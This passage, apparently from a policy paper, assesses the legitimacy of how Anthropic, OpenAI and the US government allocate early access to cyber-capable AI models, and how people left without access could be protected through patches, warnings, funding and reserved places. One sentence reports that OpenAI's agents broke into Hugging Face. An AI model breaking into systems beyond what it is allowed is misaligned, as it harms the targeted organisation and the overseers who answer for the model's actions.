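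### Accountable to Washington

Buchanan and Keohane think that the usual complaint about powerful organisations, that they lack accountability, often misses the problem. Accountability requires a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and people who can penalise them if they haven't. The World Bank had plenty of accountability, but mostly to its biggest donor countries. More accountability to those donors could have made it less responsive to the people its projects affected.

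Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two models of accountability in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. Under the delegation model, the people who grant power are entitled to hold its holder to account. Under the participation model, the people affected by the use of that power have this right. In a democracy the two groups are largely the same, because citizens both choose the government and live with its decisions, but when power is used across borders they can be almost completely separate.

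Grant and Keohane also distinguish between power-holders who carry out instructions and those who have discretion. This makes the participation model less demanding than it sounds. People abroad could let Anthropic choose the firms and hold it to account for the results, rather than tell it which ones to pick.

After the June directive, the delegation model partly worked. At a House hearing in July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but a private letter like the one to Anthropic doesn't require their formal approval. The State Department, which deals with foreign governments, therefore had no guaranteed say in an order that covered every foreign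 national in the world.

On 3 August five senators asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority and the names of the officials responsible. In their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they also requested a process that would give affected companies notice, a chance to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They wanted answers within 30 days.

People abroad could benefit from all of this, but they weren't the senators' main concern. In their letter, the senators argue mainly that unpredictable restrictions will drive customers to Chinese models and weaken American leadership. In one of their nine requests, they ask how the administration will avoid disrupting access for users in allied and partner countries, among others, but they never ask how those users could object. Because senators answer to American voters, they can help people abroad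 when the two groups want the same thing but have much less reason to do so when a restriction hurts only foreigners.

### Notice, reasons and review

Inside states, unelected officials decide who gets a licence, a benefit or a visa. A court reviewing such a decision asks whether the official acted within the law, gave notice and reasons, and listened to the person affected, not whether that person voted for the official. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argued that similar duties were developing for regulation that crosses borders, including by national agencies and private bodies.

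A trade dispute about shrimp is a useful precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban, criticising it for refusing certification without a formal hearing, a written explanation or any procedure for appeal. The United States improved the procedure but kept its restrictions, and the Appellate Body accepted them in 2001.

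Foreign governments won fairer treatment from a powerful state without a vote in its decisions. But they could rely on a trade treaty, and no comparable treaty covers early access. The procedure also protected exporting countries rather than the people who caught the shrimp. An allocator that copied this procedure exactly would hear from the hospital group it had refused, but perhaps never from the patients.

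Administrative law also requires officials to stay within their powers, and it is doubtful that the June directive did so. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of software as not being an export, and that its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the fear of foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

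Advance notice can be dangerous in an emergency. If the government had announced on 9 June that it would act against a jailbreak three days later, attackers could have exploited it in the meantime. The government could still have explained the order soon afterwards and let users respond. Standing criteria for access are rarely so urgent. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before it decides. An allocator could publish draft criteria for 30 days in several languages, then answer the main objections.

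Companies also have their own standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should find out how its activities might harm people's human rights, partly through meaningful consultation with the groups at risk. If it can't consult those groups directly, it should look for alternatives, such as independent experts. It should also provide a way for people to bring complaints to the company itself. The principles describe these steps as a company's responsibility, and they aren't legally binding.

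They clearly apply to the danger that a recipient will misuse a model against people abroad. They apply less clearly to exclusion, because refusing a hospital access to the model is not the same as attacking the hospital, although a company that sped up attackers may share the blame. Either way, Anthropic would have trouble finding out which risks its programme creates in Bolivia without asking anyone there.

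### Six questions for three allocators

These standards lead to six questions that someone outside can try to answer from public documents:

- Public criteria and a list of recipients let people check whether an allocator follows its own rules.
- Reasons and appeals help to correct mistakes about individual applicants.
- A hearing gives people abroad a chance to challenge the rules themselves, and figures on effects abroad help to show whether the programme does better than its alternatives.

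In the table, "unmet" means the named document omits the requirement or indicates that it is absent. "Unknown" means the available documents don't establish whether the requirement is met.

| Question | Anthropic's programme | OpenAI's programme | June directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria public? | Met for two tiers, partly for the third (help page, December) | Partly met (April plan) | Unmet (legal analysis, June) |
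| Are the recipients named? | Partly met (launch page, June announcement) | Partly met (April list of 17) | Unmet at the time (press report, 27 June) |
| Do those refused get reasons? | Unknown (help page) | Unknown (April plan) | Unmet (Anthropic's statement) |
| Can they appeal? | Unmet (help page) | Unknown (April plan) | Unknown (lawsuit dropped) |
| Do people abroad get a hearing? | Unmet (June announcement) | Unmet (April plan) | Unmet (senators' letter) |
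| Does the allocator report effects abroad? | Unmet (June announcement) | Unknown (April plan) | Unknown (senators' letter) |

Anthropic does best at publishing its criteria. Its help page lists the evidence it will accept from a security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access, such as a recent credit for finding a vulnerability or one of several accreditations. Two of these accreditations, CHECK and FedRAMP, are British and American government schemes. Because the list is public, a firm in Kampala can see this and complain, or use the route for smaller firms, which requires two certified testers and a recent report or client reference, among other things. The page gives much less detail about Specialized Access and does not explain what the US government looks for when it helps to review applications.

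OpenAI has published only general factors for deciding who gets access. Its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, bases access on identity, intended use, security and defensive impact. The plan does not mention explaining refusals or hearing appeals, though OpenAI may address both with applicants directly. In the plan, OpenAI promises to "democratize" cyber defence, by which it means giving the tools to more defenders, but it does not propose to share the decision about who those defenders are.

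The government did not publish the June order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security pointed out at the time. Two weeks later, it readmitted more than 100 American organisations and listed them in an annex to a private letter. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the next day that it was unclear which companies they were.

An allocator has a good reason not to publish every name immediately, because a public list would tell attackers which companies have the model and might help them find suppliers that don't. It could instead give the full list to an independent reviewer, publish the number of recipients by country and sector, and release the names later. Anthropic named 11 of the roughly 200 organisations it had picked by June, and said only that the newest 150 were based in more than 15 countries. It could have given a count for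 each country without much risk.

An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after a week, but the help page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded its powers. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so it is still unknown whether a court would have helped.

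The three allocators do worst on the two questions that concern people abroad most directly. Four of the six answers are "unmet" and two are "unknown". Before its June expansion, Anthropic consulted groups that may have included software maintainers abroad, but its account mentions no patients or bank customers. OpenAI based its April plan on conversations with security experts in American federal and state government and at major companies. The directive took effect immediately, and the talks that followed were between Anthropic and American officials.

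Reports on effects abroad would not have to reveal secrets. Anthropic has published the total number of flaws found and an estimate of the number of people at risk, but has not broken down either figure by country. In April it promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. Even a full report on those subjects could leave a Kenyan official unable to tell whether the programme had made any difference to Kenya.

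On this evidence, the June directive had the weakest claim to legitimacy towards people abroad. Anthropic's programme has a stronger claim, mainly because applicants know what they have to prove. OpenAI's programme is hard to rank because three of its six answers are unknown.

### Marking one's own work

An allocator could meet all six requirements on this checklist without treating anyone abroad better. It could publish a rule that favours firms from allied countries, name every firm it picks, and answer each refused applicant by quoting the rule. It could let a committee of its own staff hear the appeals. It could invite comments from abroad and ignore them, and report only the effects that make it look good. Critics can fairly object that standards like these let the powerful certify themselves as legitimate.

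To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane want outside groups with interests of their own to check what an organisation publishes, piece it together and explain it to others. Officials can't predict which scattered facts someone will combine into a damaging story, so they have a reason to behave well. For example, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing organisations on its help page in October and had removed them by December, and anyone who kept the older copy can ask why.

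This protection is weaker for the people who need it most. Few groups in Bolivia have the time or money to monitor an American AI company, and bad publicity only works on a company that cares about it. Buchanan and Keohane expect legislatures to impose the penalties, but the US Congress has more power over Anthropic than any other legislature does. A Bolivian group that uncovered unfair treatment would still have to persuade American politicians to care.

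Defenders of a modest standard reply that a stricter one would make every institution illegitimate and leave people abroad less protected. Lefkowitz (2016) similarly argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a fair agreement. In the invented example of the Bolivian tax program, early access prevented 105 serious attacks. The businesses that rely on the program would gain nothing from a rule that nobody may choose recipients until the whole world can vote.

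The reply is right that an impossible standard is useless. If every allocator fails it, people abroad have no reason to prefer one that publishes its criteria to one that hides them. But denying that an allocator has a right to decide doesn't mean shutting it down. A Bolivian business can reject Anthropic's authority and still install the patches. The reply also supports only a low standard, and someone other than the allocator would still need to judge whether it had been met.

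The examiner should be independent of the allocator and able to see its confidential records. People abroad should help choose the examiner and be able to add questions, because an allocator that wrote all the questions could leave out whatever it does badly. Good answers about applicants shouldn't make up for a failure to hear people who didn't apply.

A rating of "unknown" should also have a time limit. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an organisation is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information that outsiders need to judge it. If the examiner asked OpenAI in December how it explains refusals and had no answer by March, the examiner would change the rating from "unknown" to "unmet".

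## Protecting people who remain without access

Even an allocator that met all six requirements would leave most of the world's hospitals and software makers without early access, but it could still protect many of the people who depend on them. A patient needs her hospital's software to be safe, no matter who finds the flaws. The table lists five things an allocator could do for people its main list leaves out.

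| Measure | Whom it reaches | What attackers could learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting flaws and suggesting patches | Everyone who installs the update | Where the flaw is, once the patch is out | Maintainers can't keep up |
| Warning national response teams early | Countries with a capable team | The flaw itself, if a team leaks it | Someone leaks, or nobody can act on the warning |
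| Scanning software that neglected regions use | Users of programs the allocator knows about and can obtain | Which programs are weak, if the results leak | The maker ignores the results |
| Paying for repairs | Organisations that know they can apply | Very little | The money buys more findings instead of engineers |
| Reserving places | People whom the chosen teams protect | How to attack, if a team loses control of its access | A government blocks delivery |

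### Reports that outnumber repairs

Health ministries in 80 low- and middle-income countries use an open-source program called DHIS2 to manage health data. According to DHIS2, 3.2 billion people live in countries that use it. Anthropic's models found a serious flaw in the program. OSV's *CVE-2026-55084* (2026), a public record of the flaw, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and says an attacker could use it to read data from anywhere in the database.

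None of these ministries needed access to Anthropic's models to benefit. DHIS2 released a fix while its security notice was still private, so users could install it before the details came out. The developers also fixed a related flaw in three older versions (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-55082*), which helps ministries that are slow to upgrade.

Maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported in open-source software. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic and the security firms it pays had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about one in eight, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed those patches.

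VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, counts only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. That was 15 more than in September, although the total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the review, considers these figures damning.

That seems too harsh a verdict on the whole programme. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to repair its own products, the repairs don't appear there. Fixes also take time. Aspen Digital, part of an American think tank, notes that maintainers had patched only 75 of the flaws by late May.

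The ledger shows that maintainers, many of them volunteers, are now the bottleneck. Several asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Aspen Digital. Some of the reports also wasted their time. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after finding that many duplicated each other, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

Since October, open-source projects have been able to sign up for free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had checked only about 6,000 by hand. The new service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. Many people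 have searched curl's code before, so a neglected program would probably yield more real flaws.

A neglected program may also have nobody to read the reports. Its maintainers have to hear about the service and sign up, and the maker of the Bolivian tax program could not sign up if its code isn't open source. To help the accountant in La Paz, an allocator would have to learn from someone in Bolivia that the program exists, then contact the company directly.

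Sending a patch with each report could save maintainers some work. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy promises to include a candidate patch when the company has one. However, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) found that two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, seldom produced a complete fix for six difficult flaws. Their patches often blocked only some ways of using the flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Both models are older than Mythos 5.2, which may do better. But a hospital that installs a partial fix may wrongly think it is safe, so someone who knows the code still has to check the patch.

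### Warnings before the patch

An allocator could also tell national response teams about a flaw before the patch comes out. A team in Nairobi could then find out which hospitals run the flawed program, have staff ready to install the patch, and watch for attacks. This would help most in countries that patch slowly. But everyone who hears about a flaw early can leak it or use it.

The chip industry faced this choice with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors that let one program read another's secrets. Google's researchers told Intel and other chip makers in June 2017, and the companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. The news got out six days early. By then Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to the Wall Street Journal. Intel had not told the US government's response team, which learned of the flaws from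 the news. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD could only start work on fixes that day.

The embargo held for about seven months, which shows that a limited group can keep a serious flaw secret for a long time. Intel seems to have picked companies that could help it prepare fixes, which is a sensible criterion. But that criterion did nothing for the customers of a small cloud company, and it also left out the US government, even though Intel is an American company.

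Since 2008, Microsoft has given security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases its monthly patches, so that their products can block attacks on customers who haven't updated yet. About 100 companies belong to the programme. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking. In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups and looked into whether a member had leaked the details.

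It then limited what some members receive. That August, Bloomberg reported that companies in countries that legally require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer get sample exploit code. They would instead get a written description when the patch came out. This treats Chinese companies worse than others, but because of what would happen to the information. A company in any other country with such a law would face the same limit, and customers in China still get some protection. An allocator could likewise share only part of its information with a country.

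A warning can leave out the flaw itself. In October 2022 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, announced a week ahead that they would release a critical patch on 1 November. Response teams everywhere learned this at the same time, and attackers learned only the date and the name of the program. An allocator could ask recipients to give similar notice of any patch that matters to essential services. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't help a hospital with no technical staff very much.

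Anthropic's disclosure policy allows it to delay publishing a flaw's details after a patch is available if the patch is unusually hard to install or the flaw affects unusually many systems. Anthropic could use this rule for programs that are common in countries where people are slow to install patches. The delay would help less with open-source software, because attackers can study the fix itself.

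### Credits and engineers

Both companies have put money into helping defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced on 3 September that OpenAI would commit $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. The company would start in the United States, giving priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks and other organisations with few security staff. It intended to extend the offer to partner countries "in the coming weeks".

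Access has since reached partner countries, but it is unclear whether the subsidy has. On 23 September OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) lists NATO, Ukraine and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among Daybreak's users by mid-November, along with EU bodies that use OpenAI's models. The article does not connect any of this to the $1 billion and names no government in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

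OpenAI wants defenders to use up the $1 billion subsidy within six months, by early March 2027. A country that joined in January would have about two months to use it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the subsidy is credit for OpenAI's own products, so it costs the company less than $1 billion in cash would.

Access in one country can help people in others. Poland's response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik routers, Zorz reports. MikroTik is a Latvian company, and its routers are popular with small internet providers in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia. The company released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they would stop attacks it had already seen. ENISA and the EU institutions' own response team reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models, and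 maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. That rate is far higher than curl's, perhaps because of the work the teams did before reporting.

Anthropic has focused on open-source software, which people use everywhere. In August it set up a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source projects, automate scanning and patching, or try new approaches to security. It planned to begin with a few larger grants.

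Credits pay for using a model, though, and engineers seem to be scarcer, judging by the ledger. By Anthropic's figures, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch in November. If each took an engineer three days to check and repair, clearing the backlog would take about 61 engineers working for a year. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $9 million, which is about a quarter of Anthropic's fund and less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's commitment. The real cost might be higher, because few engineers know the code well enough to repair it quickly, and new flaws keep coming in. Even so, an allocator that wanted to help people abroad would probably do better to pay some maintainers' wages than to give away more scans.

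In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI so that defenders gain more than attackers, and proposed giving a small group of key software companies early access, much as Anthropic later did. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), they argue that restricting access only gains time, and that someone has to use that time to help hospitals, water companies and ports that lack security staff. They call for a broader effort, modelled on the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines.

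They propose that governments and companies decide which organisations need help first, turn the models into tools those organisations can run, and send engineers to install them. They mention a US programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch software flaws in hospitals, partly by testing on digital copies of hospital networks.

For people abroad, the first step matters most. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest judging applicants either by reach, which favours suppliers with many customers, or by how bad a failure would be, which could favour a small country's only hospital system. But they want the US government to lead the effort, starting from an American list of vital functions. They insist that the work cannot stop at national borders, but they focus on allies when they discuss other countries. A country such as Bolivia would need someone else to put its hospitals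 on the list.

An allocator could also keep the model to itself and carry out test attacks for organisations that ask. A power company in Ghana would learn which of its systems an attacker could break into, without having a tool that could break into anyone else's. The power company would need to trust the allocator's staff with a list of its weaknesses, and some governments would not let a foreign company hold such a list.

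### A reserved share

Governments have tried to reserve a share of pandemic flu vaccines for people who might otherwise go without. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of bird flu, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a framework that links access to samples with access to vaccines. Companies that want samples of potential pandemic flu viruses sign a contract with the WHO, and vaccine makers typically promise it about 10 per cent of what they produce during a flu pandemic, as a gift or at an affordable price. These promises are untested because there has been no flu pandemic since then.

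COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, home to COVAX's main supplier, held back exports when its own cases surged. A reserved place on an American company's list could fail in the same way, as ENISA found when the US government cut off its access in June.

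The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, sets a more ambitious goal. Participating vaccine makers would make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Governments agreed on this percentage but left the much harder question of who must hand over what, and when, to an annex. They decided that the agreement could not open for signature until they had adopted the annex.

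Vaccines also differ from AI models in two relevant ways. Two people can't use the same dose, but a patch for a flaw that a model finds can protect everyone who runs the program. Someone could also use a model to attack a hospital, which isn't possible with a vaccine dose. Both differences make it less important for each region to have the model itself, as long as someone examines the software that region uses.

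Suppose an allocator can support 200 recipients and would normally give every place to a global supplier, but reserves the capacity of 40 places for neglected regions. It could give those places to response teams in the regions, or keep access to the model and use the same capacity to scan software that is common there. The capacity of one place is enough to examine five programs a year, and each program has ten serious flaws.

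The response teams are new to the model and examine only half as many programs as they could, but they know the local software makers and get half the flaws repaired. The allocator's staff examine every program they can, but makers repair only 12 per cent of the flaws the staff report. That share is about the same as in Anthropic's ledger, and all the other figures are invented.

| | 40 places for response teams | Same capacity used for scans |
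|---|---|---|
| Programs examined | 100 | 200 |
| Serious flaws found | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share repaired | 50% | 12% |
| Flaws repaired | 500 | 240 |
| Flaws found but not repaired | 500 | 1,760 |

The reserved places get about twice as many flaws repaired. The scans would get as many repaired if makers fixed 25 per cent of the flaws, so an allocator that prefers to scan should also pay for repairs. The scans might still protect more people if the allocator picked programs with more than twice as many users. But it would then be choosing by number of users again, and would tend to miss the program that one small country can't do without.

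The reserved places carry a different risk, which is that someone could misuse a team's access. If each of the 40 teams had an independent 1 per cent chance each year of an attacker taking over its access, this would happen to at least one team in about one year in three. Some teams might also answer to governments that would rather use flaws than fix them. The scans do not give anyone else the tool, but they leave the allocator with a list of 1,760 unrepaired flaws that it must keep secret.

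It may be best for the teams to choose the programs and press the makers for repairs, while the allocator's staff run the scans. If the teams still got half the flaws repaired, that would be 1,000 repairs, twice as many as with the reserved places, and nobody new would have the model. The teams might struggle to follow up twice as many flaws, so the figure could be lower. They would also still depend on the allocator to keep scanning.

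### Open-weight models

Some countries may prefer not to depend on an allocator. They could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Neither a company nor an export order can disable the copies that people already have. India's response team has already practised with substitutes for Mythos.

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open models usually lag by about eight months. Aspen Digital reports that Britain's AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released that month, to be four to seven months behind the leading models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that gap has not changed, the best open models in December are about as good at this work as the best closed models were in May or June,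 after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

An open model can be more useful than a better one whose safeguards block the work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests, according to Aspen Digital, so it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A hospital group in Chengdu could do the same, regardless of Anthropic's terms of service.

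Attackers can download an open model on the same day as defenders, and nobody checks who they are or what they use it for. A country that relies on open models therefore gains independence but no head start over attackers. It also needs powerful computers, and staff who can tell real flaws from false alarms. Aspen Digital warns that tools without people to check the results produce only noise. A small country could share computers and staff with its neighbours, but arranging this would be hard in the few months before the next generation of models arrives.

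Open models also shorten the advantage of early access. If Mythos 5.2 is six months ahead of them, attackers may have something similar in six months, and any flaw that recipients haven't repaired by then will be much easier to find. An allocator that waits until its main recipients have finished before scanning neglected software may be too late.

### Help and the right to decide

An allocator that gives people abroad patches, warnings and money helps them but does not gain the right to decide for them, just as someone who feeds a village through a famine does not become its mayor. Paying the compensation that Goodin suggests would not give the allocator that right either.

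Helping people who remain without access weakens some of their complaints. In the invented example of the Bolivian tax program, giving the program's maker early access cut serious attacks on the businesses from 159 to 54. Suppose the allocator instead refuses the maker access but scans the program itself and pays for the repairs, which cuts the attacks to 60. The refusal then leads to 6 additional attacks rather than 105, so the businesses have much less reason to demand a hearing about the list of recipients.

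They have a very strong reason to demand one about the scans, because being left out of the scans would mean 99 more attacks on them. If the allocator never asks anyone in La Paz which programs matter, it has only moved the problem from one list to another. The same applies to deciding which countries' response teams hear of a flaw early.

Helping people who lack access can somewhat strengthen an allocator's legitimacy as well as reduce complaints, because Buchanan and Keohane's criteria include the benefits an organisation provides. An allocator that repairs software in neglected regions therefore has a stronger claim to legitimacy than one that could do so cheaply and chooses not to. But a generous allocator that hid its reasons would still fail some of their other criteria.

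Help may also leave people abroad more dependent. OpenAI's subsidy is due to run for six months, and a water company that builds its security around free credits may have to accept whatever terms come next. More help would not satisfy people who object mainly to the allocator's power over them.

The flu framework is better in this respect because vaccine makers sign contracts. An allocator could likewise sign a contract guaranteeing a group of response teams a fixed share of its scanning capacity for several years, with notice before the contract ended. If the contract also let the teams choose which programs to scan, they would make part of the decision themselves, and the allocator could not take that part back whenever it liked.
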